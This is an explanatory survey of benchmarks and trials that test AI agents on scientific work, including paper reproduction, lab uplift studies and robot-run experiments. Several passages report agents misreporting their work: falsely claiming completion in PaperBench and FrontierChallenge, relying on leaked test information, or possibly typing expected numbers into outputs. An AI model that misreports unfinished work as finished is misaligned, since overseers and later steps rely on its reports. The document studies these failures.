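If p = 0.9 and the agent notices every failure, q is 0.99 and the agent completes 90% of ten-step projects instead of 35%. If it notices only half of its failures, it completes 57%. The formula assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That is too optimistic for an agent that has misunderstood the method, since it will probably repeat the mistake and may not notice it.

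Mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose the agent gets 98% of steps right on the half of projects that suit it and 82% right on the rest. Its average is still 90%, but it now completes 82% of the ten-step projects that suit it and 14% of the others, or 48% overall.

These formulas can't predict an agent's success on projects from benchmark scores, because a step has no fixed size. Naming an antibody gene may take minutes, while a FrontierScience task should take hours. Some mistakes are also harmless. Tests of whole chains of steps avoid these problems by measuring success directly.

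### PaperBench

OpenAI started rubric-graded reproduction in April 2025. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave agents 20 machine-learning papers from a leading conference and told them to write the code from scratch and rerun the experiments, without looking at the original code. Each paper has a rubric, a tree that divides the paper's contribution into smaller and smaller requirements until a judge model can mark each one as met or not met. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these final requirements in total. An author of each paper helped write its rubric, which took several weeks.

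An agent earns points for writing correct code, for running it, and for matching the paper's results, so correct code that never runs still earns some points. An agent could cheat by typing the expected numbers into its output files, so the team reran every submission on a fresh computer before grading it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, earning 21.0% of the points on average, and OpenAI's o1 earned 13.2%. All the models except Claude often stopped early, reporting that they had finished or had hit a problem they couldn't solve. The team allowed 12 hours for the final run, but the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average, so the scripts probably left out most of the long experiments. When the team removed the option to stop early and told the models to work in small steps, o1's score rose to 24.4%, while Claude's fell to 16.1%.

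PaperBench also has a human baseline. Eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning tried to reproduce some of the papers. On three of these papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and o1 scored 26.6%. o1 was ahead at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after an hour, and people overtook it after about a day.

The comparison favours the people, because Starace and colleagues used the best human attempt but the average of o1's runs, and because the people could use AI assistants. Still, skilled people earned less than half of the points in 48 hours, so a score far below 100% isn't necessarily poor.

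### Reproducing papers in other sciences

Outside machine learning, an agent also has to operate specialist software and decide whether a simulation represents the right physical system. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 93 tasks from 93 papers in 12 research areas, including phone antennas, optical chips, chemistry, materials, biology and robotics. The team works at UniPat AI and had advisers from Peking University.

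One public task uses a paper about a grating, a layered structure with fine slots that resonates with light at certain wavelengths. The agent receives the paper, instructions and Meep, a program that simulates light. It has seven hours to simulate the structure without slots and with slots of four widths, find the resonances, and check that a finer simulation gives the same answer. If a resonance is too faint to identify, the agent must report that rather than copy the value from the paper.

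The agent submits a script that repeats the whole analysis. Wu and colleagues delete the agent's outputs, cut off the network and run the script from the beginning, and they grade only the files that this run produces. Programs check units and numbers, and GPT-5.6 Sol judges the rest against a rubric. The rubric's criteria fall into three stages:

- modeling, which covers the assumptions, inputs and settings
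- execution, which covers running the software properly and keeping the records
- validation, which covers the final analysis and whether the numbers support the paper's claim

A task counts as fully reproduced if the agent earns more than 90% of the points. The test includes only tasks that an expert had completed, so it is less likely that a task is impossible because the paper omits a detail. But Wu and colleagues report no human baseline, so it is unknown how often another expert would score above 90%.

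These are the results for six of the ten agents, with the average for all ten:

| Model | Fully reproduced | Average score | Modeling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.0% | 59.1% | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.9% | 58.2% | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.7% | 55.1% | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.5% | 52.5% | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% |
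| Kimi K3 | 7.5% | 49.2% | 62.4% | 60.7% | 42.3% |
| HY3 | 2.2% | 27.5% | 36.8% | 40.6% | 19.7% |
| Average of all ten | 8.6% | 49.3% | 62.7% | 61.8% | 42.9% |

GPT-6 Astra ranked first, fully reproducing 13 of the 93 tasks (13.98%). The standard error is about 3.6 points, so its one-task lead over Fable 5.1 is too small to show that it is better. PaperBench's 21.0% includes partial credit, so it is better compared with Astra's average score of 59.1%, which also does. The comparison is still rough because the papers and rubrics differ.

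The successes cluster on a few tasks. On 71 of the 93 tasks, no agent achieved a full reproduction. If each agent's successes had been spread across tasks at random, there would have been only about 38 such tasks. One or two agents succeeded on another 11 tasks. The remaining 11 account for at least 58 of the 80 successes, so agents succeeded on them more than half of the time. This resembles the example above in which some projects suit the agent and others don't. Average scores also varied by subject, from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science, although the latter has only four tasks.

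### Where the runs broke down

Wu and colleagues conclude that agents can often build and run a simulation but fail to validate the scientific claim. Of the 304 runs that scored at least 80% on both modeling and execution, only 53 fully reproduced the result.

A modeling mistake can make an agent's final numbers wrong and lose it validation points, so the low validation scores don't necessarily mean that agents are bad at checking results. Judging by the averages, validation appears to carry about two-thirds of the points, so one early mistake can greatly reduce the total score.

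This happened to Astra in a task about eight small antennas inside a phone that have to work at the same time without interfering. Astra wrote down a critical length but never used it in the shape that the software simulated. The simulations ran properly, and some results met the requirements, such as how well the antennas were isolated from one another. But the antennas reflected too much of their signal at the intended frequencies, and this reflection level was the main property Astra had to reproduce. 黄 (2026), in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点*, compares this to copying the dimensions from a blueprint correctly and then not building to them.

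In another antenna task, described in the same article, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to compare three designs. It found and corrected a port that pointed the wrong way, but never did a full run of the corrected version. It also left a square out of a formula. It scored 13.2% overall and zero for validation.

A third task required 39 simulations of a device that guides light from a fibre into a chip. Kimi K3 had the highest modeling score, but one of its solvers returned "not a number" instead of a result. Wu and colleagues recommend checking one case before running the whole series. A scientist would probably do the same, since the check takes little time and a setup mistake would spoil all 39 simulations.

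Other runs produced no trustworthy evidence. Some relied on saved results that the script couldn't regenerate, and some used information about the test that should have been unavailable. Others ended before producing anything to grade.

Taking more turns didn't reliably raise scores. Astra averaged 349 turns per task and Fable 5.1 averaged 113, yet their average scores differed by less than a point. DeepSeek took even more turns than Astra and scored 45.5%. Wu and colleagues suspect that good early decisions save work later. They note that Claude Fable 5 spent 37% of its time understanding the paper and writing the code, the largest share among the four models they examined, but a comparison of four models is weak evidence.

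### How much depends on the test

Astra does far better on Terminal-Bench-Science. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, it completes 68.1% of the tasks, compared with 63.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 40% for Claude Fable 5.1. When Terminal-Bench launched the test in August 2026, the best model in the mathematical sciences completed 33.3% of that field's tasks.

OpenAI reports that Astra scored almost three times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench-Science. On PaperBenchX, however, Astra fully reproduced only four more papers than Sol. This may be partly because many PaperBenchX tasks use commercial simulators such as Ansys HFSS, for which models have probably seen fewer public examples than for ordinary scientific code. The agent must also meet a long list of criteria that it can't see. The 14% figure is not a general estimate of how often Astra can finish scientific work.

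BixBench3, from the AI company Edison Scientific, is closer to PaperBenchX. Agents receive the raw data behind published computational biology papers and have to rebuild the analysis. A program compares their output, such as a table of active genes, with the original study's. Gemini 4 Argon had the best average score in October 2026, at 0.523. Like Astra's 59.1%, this figure includes partial credit.

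### When an agent reports that it has finished

Agents can also be wrong when they report on their own work. *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 97 scientific tasks and checked whether agents that claimed to have finished had done so. The team works for Apodex, which makes one of the 12 models.

In one task, the agent receives 18 microscope images of cells closing a wound. It must measure the open area in each image, calculate how fast the cells moved, compare two groups statistically, and submit a script, two tables, two charts and a report. It passes only if it meets every requirement in the task's rubric.

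Average scores ranged from 67.5 to 87.9 out of 100, but no agent passed more than 20 of the 97 tasks (20.6%). GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 tied for first. On the six tasks in electrochemistry and environmental science, the best agent averaged 94.9, yet no agent passed any of them. As with LabBench, this could be due to a weakness the agents share or to faulty criteria.

Su and colleagues then searched the final messages of 970 runs for claims of completion. All the runs used Claude Code as the agent software.

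| Outcome | Runs | Final message claimed completion |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 121 | 90.1% |
| Did not pass | 849 | 75.5% |

About 750 runs included a claim that the work was complete, but only 109 of them (14.5%) passed. The pass rate across all runs was 12.5%, so the claim was almost no evidence that the work was complete.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem. An agent that scored 98 and called its work complete had overlooked something small. A keyword search may also count a message such as "the analysis is complete, but one figure is missing" as a claim of completion. But 61% of the runs that scored below 50 also claimed completion, and it's hard to attribute all of those to small oversights or miscounted messages.

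Error messages were no better as a guide to whether a run passed. The software returned at least one error in 94% of the passing runs and 81% of the others. Passing agents evidently recovered from the errors they could see. Runs often failed because of mistakes that caused no error message, such as a missing result or a weak explanation.

### Why false reports matter more in a chain

A scientist who asks a model one question usually reads the answer and can notice if it is wrong. When a model works through a chain of steps, the next step may use an answer before anyone has read it. If an agent reports that it has removed faulty samples from a data set but hasn't, every later table will include them. The tables may still agree with one another, which makes the mistake harder to find. Once somebody finds it, all the later work has to be redone.

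False reports also prevent repair. Suppose another program supervises the agent and repeats once any step that the agent reports as failed. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and the agent reports every result accurately, a ten-step task also succeeds 90% of the time, as in the earlier calculation. If the agent reports three-quarters of its failures as successes, the task succeeds only 45% of the time, compared with 35% without repair. Su and colleagues measured a false-report rate close to three-quarters, but for whole tasks rather than single steps, so this calculation is only an illustration.

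Newer models may report on their work more honestly. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than the models in this study, deceives users much less than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But an agent that mistakes unfinished work for finished work will still give a false report, and only better checking can prevent that.

### Does reproduction only test obedience?

In all of these reproduction tasks, someone else chose the question and the method. A critic could therefore say that the tasks test whether an agent follows a paper's details rather than whether it can do research. A good scientist might lose points for supporting the same claim with a different simulation.

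Some failures to reproduce a paper may be due more to details the paper omits than to the agent's limitations. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes a structured format for recording research, including details that papers tend to omit, and compares agents with and without it on 150 tasks from 15 papers. Agents with the format did better on eight papers, equally well on five and worse on two. The difference is statistically significant in a test that takes its size into account (p = 0.028), but a split at least as uneven as 8–2 would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

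The main reply is that an agent's work can be checked against a known result. 量子位's *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026) points out that mathematicians can check a proof with a program such as Lean, but no such program exists for a simulated antenna or material. If an agent simulated a new antenna and left out a critical length, the result might look like a discovery. With a published antenna, the mistake shows up because the agent's numbers don't match the published ones. Also, leaving out a length or a square is a mistake by any standard, so obedience can't explain all of the lost points.

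An agent that can see a paper's results can adjust its settings until its own numbers match. Wu and colleagues leave the paper's values visible but also require evidence that the simulation is sound. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which uses astrophysics papers, hides the relevant results from the agent. The papers' authors helped write its tasks, and every answer is a number that a program can check.

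Published results can also be wrong. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) covers 39 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, and the agent has to repeat a study with different data and judge whether the finding holds up. Nineteen of the 39 findings did not meet the criteria for a successful replication, so an agent that trusted every paper would get almost half of them wrong.

### Projects without a paper to follow

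FrontierML, a test from the startup Synthetic Sciences, gives agents 25 open problems in machine-learning research instead of a paper to reproduce. One problem is to train a language model without the usual method for adjusting its connections. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that agents have 12 hours and access to H100 processors, powerful chips for training AI. The agents must decide for themselves how to measure progress, and a hidden test then scores the model or method they produce.

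None of the five models reached the test's "high-performance level" on any problem. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 0.523, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The result is hard to interpret because Radar Digital doesn't explain how Synthetic Sciences set that level or whether human researchers could reach it in 12 hours. Synthetic Sciences has released 15 of the problems with full records of what the agents did, which should let others judge whether the level is reasonable.

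Epoch AI's InnovationEval has a clearer target, which is to find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the agents have never seen. In the human technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, even though they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Owen and Bye conclude that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim that it can.

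The low score is evidence that agents have trouble with whole projects even when they don't have to follow a paper's details. But it is only one comparison, and a demanding one, because the human technique had worked well enough to publish. Many researchers trying to find something equally good would probably fail too.

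## Tests in working laboratories

A benchmark measures the quality of a model's answers, not whether they help people do better work. Someone using the model may ask the wrong question, miss a mistake in the reply, or spill a sample despite knowing what to do. The results of a randomized trial reflect these errors. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, then compare how many in each group succeed. Since only chance decides who gets the model, a difference too large to be luck must come from access to it, and this difference is called the uplift.

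Language models can help novices substantially with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on tasks that needed no laboratory, giving some of them language models and others only the internet. According to Scale Labs, which ran the study with several partners, the novices with models consistently did better than those with only the internet and beat trained experts on several tests.

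Trials in a physical laboratory are much rarer, though price isn't the main reason. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of the largest one at $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two well-known biology benchmarks. But the trial also took four people more than a year.

### Novices at the bench

Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran that trial in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked through five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Before the assignment,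 everyone had four hours of training in using language models. Nobody received protocols or help from staff.

The tasks covered skills such as handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells and joining pieces of DNA. Together they stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, because the trial was meant to inform the debate about whether AI could help untrained people misuse biology. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The main outcome, which the team had registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks (cell culture, DNA cloning and virus production).

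| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | One-sided P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The main result is nearly uninformative because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised the ratio above 1. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of three probabilities, so success was rare enough that one or two lucky participants could greatly change the result.

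The team had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates it observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If models raised the chance of success on each core task by the 25% seen in cell culture, and the tasks were independent, the chance of succeeding at all three would nearly double (1.25³ ≈ 1.95), and the trial would probably have missed that increase.

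The cell culture result is better evidence of uplift, but not strong evidence. Its P values come from one-sided tests, which don't test whether models make people worse, and a two-sided test would roughly double them. Restricting the analysis to people who attended regularly can bias the comparison if one group loses more people than the other, but this is less of a concern here because 64 people remained in each group. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

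After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate than the group without on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because someone who completes an early step is also more likely to complete the next. The models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little. A large benefit is unlikely but possible.

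In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had expected more, predicting success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that these respondents associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

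The effect may have been weak because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't easily put into words. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but a novice still has to recognize them. Participants' opinions fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and people with models thought less of them by week eight than in week two.

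The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. If so, uplift could rise as soon as the advice improves, whereas if the obstacle is hands-on skill, better models will help novices only slowly.

The cloning task allows a partial test because its first step required no manual skill. Before doing anything at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them. By the original count, 60 people in the group with models requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so most appeared to have failed at the bench.

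Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the records for SecureBio and RAND, two organizations that study biological risks from AI. Many of the 56 had requested the right pieces along with others, then used the wrong ones. According to the participants' notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used a wrong method. Only the other 29 had a plan that could have worked.

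| Stage of the cloning task, group with models | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had an unworkable plan and 17 had a workable one. Counting only people with workable plans, the success rate at the bench could be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 12 out of 56, or 21%. If the other 31 had also started with a workable plan and succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who plan carefully may also work carefully at the bench.

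A wrong plan doesn't prove that the model was at fault, since the participant may have ignored good advice or left out information the model needed. The transcripts help show the cause because they record what people asked and what the models replied. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that models frequently produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for this task.

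The transcripts can't show what would have happened at the bench after better advice, and they contain little evidence of badly handled samples. The counts above cover only the people who had models. Explaining why the two groups did equally well also requires knowing how many people with only the internet used an unworkable plan. If just as many did, the models' advice was only as good as what people found for themselves.

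Bad advice and lack of hands-on skill both seem to have mattered in the cloning task. A trial could show which mattered more by adding a third group of novices who receive a correct plan from an expert. If they succeeded much more often than novices who planned with a model, bad advice would be the main obstacle. Otherwise, it would be lack of skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better. The researchers expect a new trial to find more uplift. That seems likely for this task, which Hong and colleagues had simplified, but the newer models are far from reliable at cloning in general. GPT-6 Astra's highest pass rate at any effort setting was 44% on *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of cloning design and protocol development.

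These results from novices don't show how much a trained biologist gains from a model. She would catch some of the mistakes that misled the novices and would know what to ask next, but she also needs less help. Even among researchers, AI seems to help less with lab work than with other parts of research, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

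### GPT-5 and a laboratory run by robots

Robots can do much of the manual work, so the results of a model's designs no longer depend on a novice's lab skills. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried this with cell-free protein synthesis, a way to make proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. The mixture's many ingredients affect one another, so it is hard to improve by intuition. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find a recipe that made a fluorescent test protein at the lowest possible cost per gram.

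This is a closed loop, in which the results of one experiment determine the next. GPT-5 proposed recipes to test in a plastic plate with 384 small wells. A typical plate held 78 recipes, each repeated four times, along with controls. A program checked that the robots could carry out each design, for example that the volumes fitted in the wells. Ginkgo's robots then mixed the ingredients, incubated the plate and measured how brightly each well glowed to find out how much protein it contained. The results went back to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote a notebook entry and designed more plates.

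The loop went through six rounds in six months, and people changed the conditions along the way:

| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 had no examples and relied on its training |
| 2 | 32 | It had the results of the first round |
| 3 | 64 | People began adding ingredients that it had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | It gained internet access, analysis software and a paper on the best existing recipe; people had improved the DNA and the cell extract |
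| 5 | 62 | Nothing major |
| 6 | 128 | An expert-written rubric helped to select its designs |

These plates add up to 480, and Smith and colleagues count 29,527 recipes on them. Elsewhere they report over 580 plates and 36,000 recipes, as does OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). The larger totals may include follow-up tests.

The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than a recipe that Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford published in 2025, which cost $698 per gram. Jewett told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal".

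### Where the 40% came from

The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields. The old recipe cost $1,676 per litre and yielded about 2.4 grams. The new one yielded 3.04 grams at $422 per gram, so a litre cost about $1,280. Each litre was 23% cheaper and produced 27% more protein, and the two changes contributed about equally to the saving.

People seem to be responsible for much of the saving per litre. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the old recipe's cost, and the new recipes used less of both. But Smith and colleagues list the same amounts of both for every reaction unless otherwise noted, and their robots dispensed them in fixed volumes. GPT-5 chose the other ingredients, which account for about $65 of the nearly $400 saved per litre, going by the published figures. GPT-5 still deserves credit for the yield, since its recipes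 had to make more protein from less extract. But people had also changed the DNA and improved how they prepared the extract, and Smith and colleagues don't separate the effects of these changes from those of GPT-5's recipes.

The baseline makes it harder to separate them, because the $698 figure comes from the Stanford paper's yield and prices, not a side-by-side test in Ginkgo's laboratory. If Ginkgo had run the old recipe with its own extract and DNA, the difference between the recipes would have been easier to attribute. The improvement is unlikely to be a chance result, though. Smith and colleagues retested leading recipes in small tubes, and the six they list cost between $422 and $470 per gram, 33% to 40% below the baseline.

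People did much more than set the goal. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and did the tube tests by hand. In its notebook entries from the first round, GPT-5 criticized the variation between wells with the same recipe, which could exceed 40%. Staff traced part of this to ingredients that the robots couldn't dispense accurately, changed the stock solutions, and brought the typical variation down to 17%.

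Only two of the 480 plates had basic design flaws. In one, a conversion error by GPT-5 left only two sugars in each well. The low error rate is due to both GPT-5 and the program that checked its designs. Some designs failed the check, so Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 write twice as many as they needed.

The recipe may not work as well for other proteins. The team tried one of the leading recipes on twelve. A sensitive test detected nine, and six were plentiful enough to see on a standard gel. OpenAI says the result still needs to be shown for other proteins and other cell-free systems.

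### Claude against human protein designers

A second study from 2026 compared a model's designs with people's. Anthropic had two of its models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, design binders, which are proteins that stick to a chosen target. Many drugs and diagnostic tests rely on binders. Adaptyv, a company with an automated laboratory, made and tested the proteins without knowing which model had designed each one.

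Of 1,320 designs, 354 (26.8%) bound their target, and Claude had at least one success on 14 of 15 targets. Adaptyv excluded a sixteenth target because its measurements were unreliable. Adaptyv compared Claude's designs with entries of the same general kind from its own public design competitions. On one target, TREM2, 80% of Claude's designs worked, against 38.3% of the competitors'. Claude's best binders also bound more tightly than the winners of five of six competitions. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* notes that such work has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target.

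The outcome is a physical measurement, so scoring it doesn't require a rubric. But the comparison isn't a randomized trial, and Claude had advantages that many competitors lacked. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, points out that Claude ran existing specialist programs and followed a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) on how to run a design campaign. The run covering all the targets also used 12,500 hours of H100 processor time.

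Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, attributes most of the success to one of those programs, ESMFold2, which predicts protein structures. The prompt told Claude to use ESMFold2, and Claude scored its designs with it. Most competitors could not have used the program because it had come out only a few months earlier. Running the same programs from a fixed script, with the same scoring and computing time, would be a simple way to measure Claude's contribution. If the script did as well, the programs and whoever wrote the prompt would deserve the credit.

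Adaptyv calls the study "open-loop" because Claude never saw the results and so couldn't use them to improve its designs. Other groups are running closed-loop studies. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, from October 2026, describes agents that design molecules, have robots test them and learn from the results. The agents found strong binders for cancer targets.

### What a search for a better number can show

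The GPT-5 study is good evidence that a model can turn a goal into experiments that machines can carry out, and keep improving on its results for months. It also suggests that the model used its knowledge of chemistry, because GPT-5 proposed several of the ingredients that made the existing recipe cheap before people gave it the paper on that recipe.

The large number of experiments makes it hard to tell how good each choice was. Suppose one random recipe in 1,000 beats the record. A scientist who makes 50 random attempts has a 5% chance of finding one, but 29,500 attempts would find about 30. The real odds are unknown, and GPT-5's designs were not random. But researchers had already used other kinds of machine learning to improve such mixtures. Smith and colleagues compared GPT-5 with a published recipe, not with one of those methods. Giving a standard optimization program the same robots,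 ingredients and number of wells would show whether GPT-5's reasoning saved any experiments.

One result from the study suggests that good designs are hard to recognize in advance. In the first three rounds, another language model acted as a senior scientist and scored GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them. Some of the best recipes came from high-scoring designs and others from low-scoring ones, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without scoring.

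A single target also removes decisions that scientists usually have to make. GPT-5 didn't have to decide whether cost was the right thing to improve, and every plate gave it a number showing whether it was doing better. In most research, an experiment has to distinguish between explanations, and someone has to work out which result would do that. When Reilly and colleagues tested agents, the agents did worst at designing such experiments.

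Finding a cheaper recipe doesn't require knowing why it works. In the last round, recipes with spermidine, an inexpensive additive, typically made almost twice as much protein as recipes without it. GPT-5 suggested that spermidine stabilizes the machinery that makes proteins. But GPT-5 had chosen which recipes contained it, and those recipes may have been better in other ways too. Isolating spermidine's effect would require testing the same recipes with and without it. Smith and colleagues say that this and GPT-5's other explanations are plausible but need further experiments.

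## Case reports of AI contributions to new results

While GPT-5 was searching for a cheaper recipe for making proteins, people were also improving the DNA and the cell extract, so it is hard to tell how much of the saving was due to the model. The same difficulty arises with most reports that AI has helped to produce a new result. Such a case report describes one project, and it is most useful when it shows who contributed which step. Five questions cover most of what a reader needs to know:

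- Who posed the problem?
- Who had the main idea?
- Who carried out the derivation, search or experiment?
- Who checked the result?
- How many attempts failed?

Most reports answer the first four questions at least in part, but few answer the fifth.

### Two rediscoveries by GPT-5

Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, collected cases from mathematics, physics and biology in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). In some cases, a scientist asked the model for a result he already had but the model had not seen.

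One case concerns gradient descent, which finds the lowest point of a function f by repeatedly stepping downhill. Each step is xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − η∇f(xₙ), where η sets the step size. A recent paper studied how large η can be under the condition that no step lowers f by more than the previous step did. The answer depends on L, which measures how sharply the slope of f can change. The paper's first version proved that the condition holds for η up to 1/L and can fail above 1.75/L. A second version closed the gap by proving that it holds up to 1.75/L.

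Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked it to improve the condition. After about 17 minutes, it had a proof for 1.5/L. Write Dₖ for the decrease at step k and Δₖ for the change in the gradient. The proof combines standard inequalities to show that

Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ ≥ (3/(2L) − η)‖Δₖ‖².

The right-hand side can't be negative if η is at most 1.5/L, so the decreases never grow. GPT-5 closed two-thirds of the gap, using a different argument from the human proof. Bubeck thinks most experts would have needed a few days.

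The other case concerns waves around a rotating black hole. The physicist Alex Lupsasca had found unexpected symmetries in the equation for these waves, which are transformations that turn one solution into another. These symmetries help explain why tides don't deform black holes. When he asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries, it replied after five minutes that there were none beyond trivial ones. He then started a new conversation and asked about the same equation in flat space, where there is no black hole. The model solved that, and when he repeated the original question, it found the right answer in 18 minutes.

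| | Step size | Black-hole symmetries |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The paper's authors; Bubeck chose the paper | Lupsasca |
| Main idea | GPT-5, building on the first version | GPT-5, after Lupsasca chose an easier problem to start with |
| Derivation | GPT-5 | GPT-5 |
| Check | Bubeck | Lupsasca, against his own result |
| Failed attempts | None, on Bubeck's first try | One |

Lupsasca knew the symmetries existed when he chose the warm-up problem, and that choice was a real contribution. A physicist who didn't know might have believed the model's first reply and stopped. Bubeck and colleagues also warn that results can depend on small details of the prompts, which makes them hard to reproduce.

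### An old experiment in immunology

The same collection includes a case from an experimental science. Derya Unutmaz's laboratory had grown human T cells, a kind of immune cell, with 2-DG, a molecule that interferes with their use of sugar. More of the cells than usual turned into an inflammatory type, and the laboratory didn't know why. Several years later, Unutmaz showed GPT-5 Pro a figure from the experiment, and the model proposed a mechanism and experiments to test it.

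GPT-5 also predicted that a brief dose of 2-DG during the manufacture of CAR-T cells (T cells engineered to attack cancer) would make them better at killing cancer cells. The laboratory had already seen this effect in unpublished work. The laboratory posed the problem, ran the experiments and checked the explanation that GPT-5 proposed.

The successful prediction is weaker evidence of GPT-5's understanding than it may seem. The dose could only help, hurt or make no difference, so a guess had a fair chance of being right. No model answered more than about a quarter of the SciPredict questions on experimental outcomes correctly, and a scientist who tries several predictions is more likely to write up one that worked. Unutmaz values the explanation highly and says the model compressed months of reasoning into minutes. But the cells could get better at killing cancer for a different reason than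 the one GPT-5 gave, and it would take more laboratory work to decide between the two.

### The unit distance problem

Mathematical results are easier to check. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model settled Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs of points, among n points on a plane, can be exactly one unit apart.

A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A distance that occurs in many directions gives more. On a grid of whole-number points, each point away from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances, which makes about 8n pairs. Using larger numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways, Erdős reached n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he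 conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

The model found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs exactly one unit apart for infinitely many n, where δ is fixed and greater than zero. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi with a and b integers. The model replaced them with a sequence of number systems of increasing dimension and projected their points onto the plane. If a system of size f supplies N = Aᶠ points, and each point has about Bᶠ others exactly one unit away, with A and B fixed and greater than 1, then the number of pairs is about ½N^(1 + log B/log A). The term log B/log A stays fixed as N grows, while the corresponding term for Erdős's grid shrinks.

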